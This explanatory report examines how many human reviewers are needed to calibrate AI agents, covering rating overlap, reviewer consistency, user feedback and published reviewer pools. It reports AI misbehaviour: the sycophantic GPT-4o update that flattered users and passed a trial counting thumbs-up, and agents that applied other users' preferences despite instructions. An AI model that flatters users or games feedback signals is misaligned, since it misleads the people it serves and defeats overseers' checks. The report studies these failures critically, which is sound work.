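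For German, the rankings were also about twice as stable when one translator rated every system's version of a document as when the versions went to translators at random. A harsh translator who rates every version marks down all the systems rather than only some. To compare its old agent with a new one, the support company should therefore have the same employee judge both replies to an email.

Riley and colleagues also varied how evenly the translators shared the work. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for German, but for Chinese, rankings were more stable when one translator rated most of the documents in each group. The Chinese translators agreed less than the German ones about individual documents but more about the overall ranking. Any Chinese translator who rated many documents therefore tended to reach the usual ranking, while one who rated only a few added noise. Riley and colleagues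 still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce the noise.

The Chinese result is a reason to be wary of using stability as the goal. If the support company's lead reviewed every email, repeated evaluations would probably agree closely even if no customer shared her tastes. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that a more stable ranking could be further from the true one. They had only three ratings per document, so they could not test the large panels that did well in DICES.

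### Matching overlap to the purpose

Much of the conflict arises because the two studies measured different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores. One unusual rating has little effect on an average over many documents, and rating more documents also reduces the risk that a few documents that happen to suit one system will skew the ranking. Mean absolute error in DICES depends on how people split over each conversation, which a single label can't show.

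The tasks also differed in how subjective they were. The translators were experts who followed detailed guidelines, while the DICES reviewers were a deliberately diverse group judging what counts as safe. Even so, the translators did not agree closely on single documents. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement between pairs of translators averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Across all the documents they shared, agreement rose to 0.69 and 0.85.

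Disagreement about individual items therefore does not by itself justify more labels per item. If it averages out over many items, as much of it did for the translators, the company can have reviewers label new emails instead. If a reviewer consistently leans one way, as the lead does on apologies, the company still needs more reviewers, whether or not they judge the same emails.

For training, the little evidence available favours labelling more items once each over labelling fewer items several times. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Lin and others that recommended this, at least for training data, and OpenAI did it with most of InstructGPT's comparisons. In the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues, averaging three ratings worked better than using one person's, but the experiment kept the number of replies fixed, so it didn't test whether the extra labels would have helped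 more on new replies. Some methods, including the ensembles that reproduce a split in opinion, require items that more than one reviewer has labelled.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) argues that when a question has no objective answer and each item has several labels, a company should usually score a model against each reviewer separately and then average the scores. Scoring it against the majority vote ignores the size of the majority. Suppose an automated judge sides with the minority on two emails, one that divides people 90 to 10 and one that divides them 60 to 40. Scoring against the majority vote treats these as equal errors, even though siding with the minority lowers the judge's average agreement with individual reviewers by 80 percentage points on the first email and only 20 on the second.

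Resnick and colleagues prove that under this approach even one randomly chosen reviewer per item gives an unbiased estimate of the average score, though more reviewers make the estimate more precise. For a question with a right answer, such as a refund deadline, they recommend checking the answer directly if possible. The company can look up the deadline in its policy, which is cheaper and more reliable than asking five people.

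If the company wants to cover many emails and also see where reviewers disagree, it could have several reviewers judge a small shared set and one reviewer judge each remaining email.

### Reviewers who contradict themselves

Having two reviewers judge the same items can show that they disagree, but not whether either would give the same answer again. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, Converse reported that on many policy questions, people's answers months apart were almost unrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes, because the people giving them had no stable opinion to report.

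Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important, and from measurement artefacts, such as a misread reply. They looked for all three in PRISM, the dataset of people's conversations with 21 models. In 44 cases, a person's scores for the same reply from the same model to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a standard greeting in reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

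They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled opinion. All 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. This is largely because they treated an inconsistency as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind it. PRISM's design may also explain some of the variation. The slider didn't show people the number they were giving, and the same greeting could have appeared beside better or worse replies on different occasions.

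The 44 cases don't show how common the problem is. The main text reports inconsistent scores in about 20% of similar pairs in PRISM, but more than half of the inconsistent pairs contained different replies, which people may have good reason to score differently. An appendix gives the rate as 55% with the same thresholds.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a second test on *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark in which US reviewers rated how harmful prompts were. They picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except for the wording. In 16.7% of cases, a reviewer's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One reviewer gave two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls scores of 100 and 0.

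However, the average score for the second reactor prompt was also 15 points lower, so many reviewers may have seen a real difference between the two prompts. A single researcher had decided which prompts were equivalent. When both prompts asked for public information about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of reviewers gave them scores that far apart.

### Filtering out inconsistent reviewers

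Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent reviewers reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five reviewers for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew from the more consistent half of reviewers instead of from everyone. Their appendix doesn't fully support the 18.6% figure, because it doesn't give the total number of prompts, which would have to be about 91.

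Drawing from the less consistent half changed the verdict for 11 prompts. Some verdicts would probably change with either half, because panels of five often get narrow majorities wrong. The appendix doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen halves, which would show how much of the effect comes from consistency.

The measure of consistency is also questionable, because it doesn't use repeated items. It sorts the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates how much each person's scores vary within a theme:

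inconsistency = variance of a person's scores within a theme / expected variance for a random set of that person's scores

A high value on the theme-based inconsistency measure can mean that a reviewer answers erratically or that they distinguish carefully between mild and serious prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues expected such distinctions in their test of paired prompts. For example, they counted it as consistent to score a graphic request about animal cruelty more than 15 points above a milder one. The same gap would raise a reviewer's inconsistency on the theme-based measure.

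The more consistent half of reviewers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one raises the average by about 6.6 points. That may reduce noise, but it also removes many of the more permissive reviewers, and the data don't show that the stricter ones are right. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the difference in consistency, so removing the less consistent reviewers may change the panel's opinions while leaving its demographic mix roughly intact.

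*PluriHarms* draws a different conclusion from the same reviewers. Models adapted to individuals predicted people's ratings better than models based on a consensus, which suggests that much of the disagreement was stable enough to learn. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### Testing reviewers with repeated items

Showing a reviewer the same item twice gives more direct evidence of inconsistency. Suppose a colleague at the support company picks the plain draft for 30% of emails. She may always pick it for the same emails, perhaps those from customers who only want a tracking number, in which case her answers to a repeated email will always match. If she is choosing at random, they will match only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Her overall rate is 30% in both cases, so the rate alone can't distinguish them.

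A simple pass mark would still be unfair. If the lead chose at random but picked the plain draft 90% of the time, her first and second answers would match 82% of the time. A pass mark of 70% would keep her and remove the colleague, although both were choosing at random. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives both a score of zero. The company should also swap the order of the two drafts the second time, so that someone who always clicks on the left doesn't appear consistent.

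Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and preferably in a different session. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Even 20 repeats give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's consistency. Someone whose answers match 80% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 62% to 98%. Twenty repeats are enough to identify people who answer almost at random, but not to rank the rest.

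Consistency also doesn't show that a reviewer is applying the intended standard. Someone who thinks "helpful" means "short" will give the same answers every time. The lead would probably pass a consistency check too, whether or not customers share her dislike of apologies. A colleague who changes her mind between two drafts may find both acceptable. Removing her would lose that information, which an "unsure" option would record.

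The company can reduce these risks by checking the items first. If most reviewers contradict themselves when judging replies to "Hello", it can drop those items rather than the reviewers.

At a repeat rate of 5% to 8%, the lead's 600 labels would include 30 to 48 repeats, while each colleague's 100 would include five to eight. The company could therefore assess only the lead's consistency unless it gave her colleagues more repeats. Otherwise, if it kept only reviewers who had proved consistent, it might keep only the lead.

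## What happened in deployed products and workplace agents

A company can repeat items, or show one email to several reviewers, only if it chooses what the reviewers judge. Users of a public chatbot write their own prompts and decide whether to rate the replies. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on such ratings and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous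 version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which score replies for accuracy, safety, whether users like them and other qualities. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

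Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points lower on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank reply wins by 0.4 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points, even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company's mistake was focusing too much on short-term feedback. Neither post reports a test of the update without the new signal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

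Three kinds of check failed to stop the launch.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |

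The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both counted the same clicks. A model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up tends to do well in a trial that counts them, whether it is useful or just agreeable. The expert testers could apply a different standard, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. In Coyne's terms, they were extending the designers' judgement, and a few well-briefed people can do that better than a large number of users.

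The episode shows the risk of relying on self-selected feedback, even from many users. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, and neither post suggests that a few individuals dominated the ratings. But the ratings came only from people who chose to click, and recorded how a reply felt at the time rather than whether the advice worked out, so more ratings of the same kind would not have helped. Participants in PRISM-X also tended to rate flattering replies more highly, so even a random sample of users might have pushed the model the same way.

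After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat deception, hallucination, and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases, though the volunteers would be another self-selected group. In its earlier post, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users choose between several default personalities.

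The posts document a fault that reached the public. They mention mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but don't report specific cases of harm.

### Who leaves a rating

OpenAI's posts don't give the share of users who rate replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 200 replies (0.6% of turns) in about 120 conversations (2% of the total). The paper's averages imply roughly 370 users. At most about 120 of them rated anything, and the number could be far smaller if a few people gave most of the ratings. Developers using a workplace tool may also behave differently from the public.

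The paper's alternative was to infer satisfaction from what developers typed next. This covered about 67% of conversations, since the rest had only one user message. Strong reactions were still rare. About 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% were extremely positive.

Feedback clicks can also be mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's Claude, reports that 75.7% of ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, from samples of 42,857 each month. According to the study, people who click are a self-selected group, and the conversations they rate may differ from ordinary ones. The percentages therefore don't show that three quarters of all users were satisfied.

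Selection can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the support company tries a frank agent and a warm one, and satisfied customers are more likely to click when the agent was warm.

| Agent | Customers satisfied | Satisfied customers who click | Dissatisfied customers who click | Share of ratings that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 70% | 1% | 1% | 70% |
| Warm | 60% | 3% | 1% | 82% |

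The warm agent satisfies fewer customers but gets better ratings. If each agent served 100,000 people, the company would have 1,000 ratings for one and 2,200 for the other. The margins of error would be small, but the company would still pick the wrong agent.

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about how they gave feedback. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs buttons, 63% had compared a regenerated reply with the original, and 29% had written a comment. The researchers sought out people who had given feedback, so these percentages are not participation rates for all ChatGPT users.

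More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. About 41% had used AI or data science tools seriously before ChatGPT, and 21% had worked in the field. People who used ChatGPT daily were more likely to click the thumbs buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, but both associations were weak. Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and warn that their sample does not represent ChatGPT's users or the people who rate its replies. The survey also dates from ChatGPT's first six months, and ChatGPT has gained many more users since then.

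People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product's performance. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Of the 78 respondents who explained why they had given no feedback through the interface, 35% didn't know that they could, which was the most common reason. A company that waits for complaints about tone or fairness may therefore receive few even when many users are unhappy.

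User ratings can still be valuable. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' reports of false answers, together with other labelled comparisons, to make GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. But a 2025 study found that only a few hundred feedback entries could change a model's behaviour for all its users.

### Filtering careless clicks

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know their own questions better than hired reviewers do, but have no obligation to choose carefully. The company can't easily check their choices by repeating a question or inserting one with a known answer, as it could with hired reviewers.

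Their solution is to take the two replies from different models, A and B, where A is usually better. If p is the share of people who prefer A's reply, the chance that a particular user picks it is:

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone whose choices follow the population's. If the population picks A 70% of the time (p = 70%), a fully attentive user also picks A 70% of the time, a half-attentive user 60%, and a user who clicks at random 50%. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their past choices and keeps only the labels from attentive users. In Cai and Li's experiments, the filtered labels produced better-aligned models.

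Like the reliability weights in *RE-PO*, the method can misclassify unusual taste as carelessness. Someone who sincerely prefers B's style and picks it 60% of the time is further from the majority than someone choosing at random, and would get an attentiveness of about zero. If A were a flattering model that most people liked, the filter would tend to remove the people who preferred frankness. The method also needs a long history for each user, because someone choosing at random will pick A in at least seven of ten comparisons about 17% of the time.

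### How one complaint becomes everyone's rule

A company usually knows who reviews its workplace agents, but it may have very few reviewers. Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing company data, describes a design for its customers' AI agents in *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*. In this design, feedback changes the information an agent retrieves but not the model's weights. The demonstration uses a sales agent that answers questions about a retailer's orders.

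A user asks how many orders the retailer had in 2025, and the agent answers 11,450. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes, "Order count looks too high." An identifier links the complaint to the original question, the database query and the results. A language model uses these to draft a case file, which lists the inclusion of test orders as a suspected but unconfirmed cause and leaves a question for a person to answer.

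That person is the domain owner, who can approve, edit or reject the draft. The owner confirms that orders in the "internal" channel are tests and approves a lesson that excludes them from all metrics. The software stores the lesson in a table and retrieves it whenever someone asks a related question. When a different user asks about orders from January to June 2026, the agent answers 5,451 instead of 5,734.

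The user complained about a count of orders, but the approved lesson covers every metric. This is correct in the demonstration. If the internal orders had been real purchases by staff, though, the same approval would have cut about 5% from everyone's order counts, an error that is easy to overlook.

Snowflake tested three such lessons: leave out test orders, treat revenue as net revenue, and start the fiscal year in February. On 33 new questions, the agent's accuracy was 48% without its memory and 100% with it. The questions covered different periods, regions and metrics, so the agent had learned more than the answers to the original complaints.

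An agent with a perfect score on 33 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 9%. More seriously, all three lessons were facts about an invented company, and the scoring treated them as correct. The test therefore can't show what happens when an owner approves a bad lesson or when two departments disagree. For example, a finance team may use "revenue" to mean net revenue while a sales team uses it to mean gross. If the finance team's owner approves a lesson defining revenue as net, the agent could score 100% against that definition and still give the sales team figures it doesn't want.

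One knowledgeable owner is probably enough for most facts of this kind, but the same process causes problems when it handles matters of taste. If the support company's lead approved a lesson against apologies, a test that scored new replies against that lesson would show excellent results even if the lesson was a bad one.

### Thirty-two comments from experts

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, offers a chatbot called Knowledge Assistant that answers questions using a company's documents. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* explains how experts correct the chatbot in ordinary language. In one example, the chatbot recommends a date function that exists in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, the one its users prefer. After an expert points this out, the chatbot also gives PostgreSQL answers to other database questions.

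The software stores each comment and must determine which later questions it applies to and which part of the system to adjust. The PostgreSQL comment should affect a question about subtracting dates but not one about drawing charts. It changes both the search for relevant documents and the wording of the answer.

Databricks tested the method on questions about its own documentation. Its researchers defined a set of expert expectations, wrote short comments based on them, and had LLM judges score the assistant's answers to new questions. With up to 32 comments, the share of answers that met the expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. Agreement with separately written reference answers rose by 12 percentage points, so the comments also made the answers more complete by a standard other than the experts' expectations.

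The test used held-out questions but no separate group of experts. The comments and one of the two scores came from the same expectations, so a rise to 80% means that the assistant learned what those experts wanted, whether or not other experts would have wanted it. The method is attractive because it is fast, but one person could write 32 comments in an afternoon and reshape the assistant before anyone else has looked at it.

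According to Databricks' *Use Knowledge Assistant to create a high-quality chatbot over your documents*, an expert needs "Can Manage" permission to give feedback. That permission also lets them edit the agent's configuration and grant permissions to others. Experts attach guidelines to sample questions, and each guideline takes effect as soon as they save it. The instructions don't mention a second approval. But only the assistant's creator can add or remove a document source.

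Companies can import guidelines from a table with fields for an identifier, the request, the guidelines, metadata and tags. The table has no dedicated field for a guideline's author, although a company could record this in the metadata. The sample code for copying an assistant to another workspace transfers its settings and knowledge sources, but only the question and guidelines from each example. Unless a company keeps its own record, it may be unable to tell how many people wrote its guidelines.

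The same experts can also influence how the company tests the agent. Databricks' *Collect feedback and build datasets* explains how developers, domain experts and end users can attach a correct answer to a recorded conversation, which then becomes a test case for later versions. MLflow, software for tracking and evaluating AI applications, has a method called MemAlign that adapts an LLM judge by extracting general principles from experts' explanations. If the support company's lead wrote the agent's guidelines, the test answers and the explanations for the judge, her dislike of apologies would affect all three. The agent would then pass its tests because they reflected the same preferences as its guidelines, which is much the same reason GPT-4o passed its user trial.

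### Who can change the agent, and who can change it back

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer support feedback loop that involves more people. The software shows a support worker two suggested replies while they help a customer. The worker picks the better one, says whether they used it, comments on it, and adds any missing information. A human expert and a language model then check these annotations against the conversation and flag conflicts before the feedback is used for training.

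| System | Who can change shared behaviour | How it handles conflicts | How to undo a lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake's design | Any user can complain, but one domain owner approves each lesson | Gives no rule for lessons that contradict each other | Describes no procedure, though each lesson is a separate row in a table |
| Databricks' Knowledge Assistant | Anyone with "Can Manage" permission | Gives no rule for guidelines that contradict each other | Users can delete a question from the list of examples |
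| *Agent-in-the-Loop* | Support workers, subject to review | A human expert and a language model flag conflicts | Once a label has trained the model, deleting it has no effect until the company retrains |

A written lesson is easier to remove than a preference that has changed a model's weights. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but that also discarded any improvements from the update. Someone still has to notice that a lesson is wrong before deleting it, and in Snowflake's design the person best placed to notice may be the owner who approved it.

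The expert's review in the support loop adds little independent judgment if the expert also wrote the guidance that the workers follow. The review would then be better at catching careless work and factual mistakes than at catching a preference that the expert and the workers share.

Neither Snowflake nor Databricks reports a case in which an agent learned one expert's taste and annoyed its other users. The way the systems work makes this a risk, but how often it happens is unknown. Neither company's test would have detected it, because neither asked people who had given no feedback whether they preferred the changed agent. The support company could test this with little effort by showing ten customers replies from before and after a batch of lessons and asking which they prefer, without saying which were which.

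### General corrections and personal requests

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, distinguish personal requests from corrections that should apply to anyone who asks the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. This feedback is useful for that user's next recipe, but another user may want bacon.

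Researchers took criticism from real chatbot conversations and used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, to decide which comments should apply to all users. It selected 47.9% of them. If that share held for a workplace agent, a company that turned every complaint into a shared rule would be imposing one person's request on everyone just over half the time. Employees discussing work may make fewer personal requests than people in everyday chatbot conversations, so each company would need to check its own feedback.

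A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, marked 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect, and didn't know enough to judge the rest. The model would accept 479 of every 1,000 comments. At that error rate, about 37 of those 479 would be personal requests, if its mistakes were split evenly between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting comments. The true number could be higher, because the annotator saw the model's reasoning and may have been persuaded by it. Having only one annotator also makes it impossible to measure how often people disagree about what counts as personal. For example, the support company's lead sees "Leave out the apology" as a general correction, while her colleagues see it as a personal request.

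In the main experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model repair a reply by having a large and a small model revise replies with and without the user's criticism. A year earlier, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) had questioned whether it does, describing such feedback as a noisy signal for training.

| Replies | Model | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
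|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately corrupted | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Deliberately corrupted | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| From real conversations | Large | 70% | 89% |
| From real conversations | Small | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in all four cases. The results for corrupted replies are more reliable than those for real conversations because the researchers knew what was wrong. Automated and human verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed well for corrupted replies (kappa 0.81) but much less for real conversations (kappa 0.24). The experiment used feedback to revise individual replies, not to train a model, so it doesn't show whether the next user would benefit.

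Don-Yehiya and colleagues think earlier studies undervalued feedback because LLM judges often failed to recognise the improvement. When the large model had repaired a corrupted reply only with the help of feedback, an LLM judge picked the repaired version over the unrepaired one just 54.6% of the time, barely above chance. For the small model's repairs, the figure was 80.9%.

When a company uses an automated judge to decide which lessons an agent keeps, the judge will often miss the corrections the agent most needs, because a model that can't find a mistake without help tends to be worse at judging whether someone else has fixed it. A person who knows the refund policy, for example, is a better judge of a lesson about refunds.

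Labelling a preference with its owner's name does not always stop an agent from applying it to someone else. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) examined agents that share memories between users. In one version, the software labelled each preference with its owner and instructed the agent to put the current user first. For one benchmark, the prompt also prohibited copying another user's preferred values into the final action. Agents sometimes did so anyway, in one case copying someone else's habit of ordering a drink hot and in another a stranger's taste for business-class flights. Coding agents adopted another user's naming convention and broke the rule of the person they were working for.

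These cases came from an audit of failed benchmark tasks, so they show that such mixing happens but not how often customers of a real product would see it. The support company would be safer storing personal preferences separately, where an agent serving someone else can't retrieve them.

### When learning on the job makes an agent worse

Some agents could learn from their users every day without anyone approving what they learn. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated this with small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each result. A judge then chose which attempts the model would train on overnight. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, some for as long as a year.

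Most of them used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The model first scored about 13 out of 100, and its later score depended heavily on what determined the lessons.

| What decided the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true result | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
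| A reader of users' reactions that often mistook politeness for approval | 23 | – |
| A stricter reader that first looked for a clear verdict | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

Runs with the same reader varied widely, which the averages don't show. With the less strict reader, two of five runs reached 55 or more, and three collapsed to between 0 and 3. In the collapsed runs, the user had politely given up ("thank you so much for trying") and the reader had counted this as success, so the model trained on its own failures. With the stricter reader, four of five runs stayed between 53 and 60 for two weeks, but the fifth collapsed after training on one such failure on its first night.

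Early mistakes did the most damage because there were few other lessons to outweigh them. In seven of the 20 runs that used a reader of reactions, the agent learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven runs ended at or near zero. A workplace agent with few stored lessons could be similarly vulnerable to a bad one until someone deletes it.

Keeping failures out did not prevent a decline in the long run. The four surviving runs with the stricter reader fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were still sound. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true result decided. Kongsilp doesn't know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

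Another experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which the customer can't see the company's database. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all their flights, the agent failed to do it, and the customer thanked it warmly. The reader interpreted such reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it chose as lessons were failures. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%.

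The bad lessons don't explain all of that fall, because models that learned only from real successes also declined, from 23% to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The clearest contrast was on airline tasks, where the larger model ended at 35% after learning from real successes and at 2% after learning from customers' reactions.

More users would not solve this problem, because customers who can't see whether a refund has gone through will thank the agent whether or not it has. The support company would have to look up the refund in its payment system before treating a thank-you as evidence. Customers can judge whether a reply was courteous, so their reactions are still useful for that question if enough different people give them.

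All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and he designed the WebShop shoppers himself. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, a more basic skill than writing a good email. Larger models may judge their own work better and be harmed less by a bad lesson. The experiments show one way that learning on the job can fail, but they don't document a failure in a commercial product.

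The models that learned only from real successes probably got worse partly because their training examples were unbalanced. About three quarters came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often, even though the practice set contained more than twice as many retail tasks. The larger model improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it had never practised. Its fall from 11% to 6% on retail tasks could have been chance. The support company could have the same problem even with perfectly accurate feedback, because five people review its late-parcel emails and only one reviews its refunds.

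## Reviewer numbers in published practice and existing standards

Few developers publish a reviewer count that the support company could copy, and standards bodies and lawmakers set most official minimums for purposes other than calibrating AI agents.

### Published review pools

Two detailed accounts from 2022 are OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers the data Anthropic collected for its early assistants. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, and *ResponseRank* (2025) gives further details of MultiPref, another newer dataset. For *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis searched the documents of companies that make commercial models for information about reviewers.

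| Pool | Year of account | People | Spread of labels | Recruitment | Reported demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 | About 830 training prompts each on average | Upwork and Scale AI, with a screening test | Mostly from the US or Southeast Asia, 75% under 35 (19 respondents) |
| Anthropic | 2022 | About 30 regular workers and a larger general group | About 20 people supplied about 80% | Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Upwork | Regular workers: 68% white, 89% under 45 (28 respondents) |
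| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | Not given | About 1.4 million comparisons in total | Screening tests, possibly only for people who wrote sample replies | Not given |
| MultiPref | 2025 | 227 | Four labels per comparison, about 184 each on average | Two experts and two crowdworkers per comparison | Experts have a graduate degree in the subject |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Over 6,400 | Three to five labels per comparison, about 19 retained labels each on average | Scale AI and Translated, with extra requirements for specialists | 77 countries and regions |
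| GPT-5 and Claude 4 | 2025 | Not given | Not given | Claude 4: outside data-work companies; GPT-5: not given | Not given |

The averages are totals divided by headcounts, so they don't show how evenly people contributed.

A few people can supply most of a large dataset, as Anthropic found. Its researchers invited US-based MTurk workers with the site's Masters qualification, then looked for the most prolific. Roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. Anthropic was still choosing its regular workers at that stage, so the shares in the finished dataset may differ. If those 20 contributed equally, the effective number of reviewers was at most 31, however many others supplied the remaining 20%. Anthropic's demographic survey had 143 respondents.

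The pay arrangements also affected how much each worker's preferences counted. About half of the 30 regular workers came from Upwork, where Anthropic paid by the hour, and half from MTurk, where it paid by the task. The MTurk workers took on more tasks and had an incentive to finish conversations quickly. In a typical week, they supplied 80% to 85% of the regular workers' comparisons, so their judgement had four to six times as much weight as that of the Upwork workers. This imbalance reduces the effective number of regular workers from 30 to 22 at most. The paper gives no indication that Anthropic intended it.

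Anthropic chose its regular workers by the quality of their conversations, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. It mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. That works best when many people judge independently, but about 20 people supplied most of the judgements, and Anthropic discussed difficult cases with the regular workers on Slack. Its researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Agreement that low would be a problem if the workers were meant to reproduce the researchers' judgement, but less so if they were meant to show what other people find helpful.

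The regular workers may also have been younger than the general group. Of the 115 general workers who answered the survey, 18 were 55 or older, but none of the 28 regular workers were. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But half of the regular workers came from Upwork, so Anthropic's selection of MTurk workers may not be the only cause. The regular group also included one Black respondent.

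Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 reviewers because a small team made it easier to communicate closely with people doing the task full-time. They did not calculate the number statistically. They chose candidates partly for agreement with the researchers, with a rough cut-off of 75% for both flagging sensitive text and ranking replies. Selecting for agreement suits reviewers who are meant to apply the designers' judgement, but not a panel meant to represent customers.

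For legal reasons, OpenAI couldn't hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. It also used at most 200 prompts from each account to limit the influence of individual customers, but the paper describes no similar limit on labels from each reviewer.

HelpSteer3-Preference had about 160 times as many reviewers as InstructGPT, but its filtering removed much of their disagreement. Reviewers scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). HelpSteer3-Preference kept the three closest scores for each pair and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, on the grounds that the task was probably too subjective or that reviewers had missed something.

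Suppose five people compare two late-parcel replies, and three give a score of 2 while the other two give −2. The filter keeps only the three matching scores, so the dataset records a clear preference and doesn't show that 40% of reviewers disagreed. If everyone had chosen between 2 and −2 by tossing a coin, the comparisons that passed the filter would still show perfect agreement. Real reviewers use the whole scale, so the effect is smaller in practice. But the reported agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89, partly results from the filter, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Like the filters for careless reviewers, this one can remove sincere minority preferences along with mistakes.

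Thousands of reviewers may also share habits if they come from the same supplier. Reviewers from Scale AI judged general, science and coding tasks, and their scores clustered near 2 and −2, while reviewers from Translated judged tasks in other languages, and their scores clustered near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its reviewers, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving less difference between the replies. Each supplier handled different tasks, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

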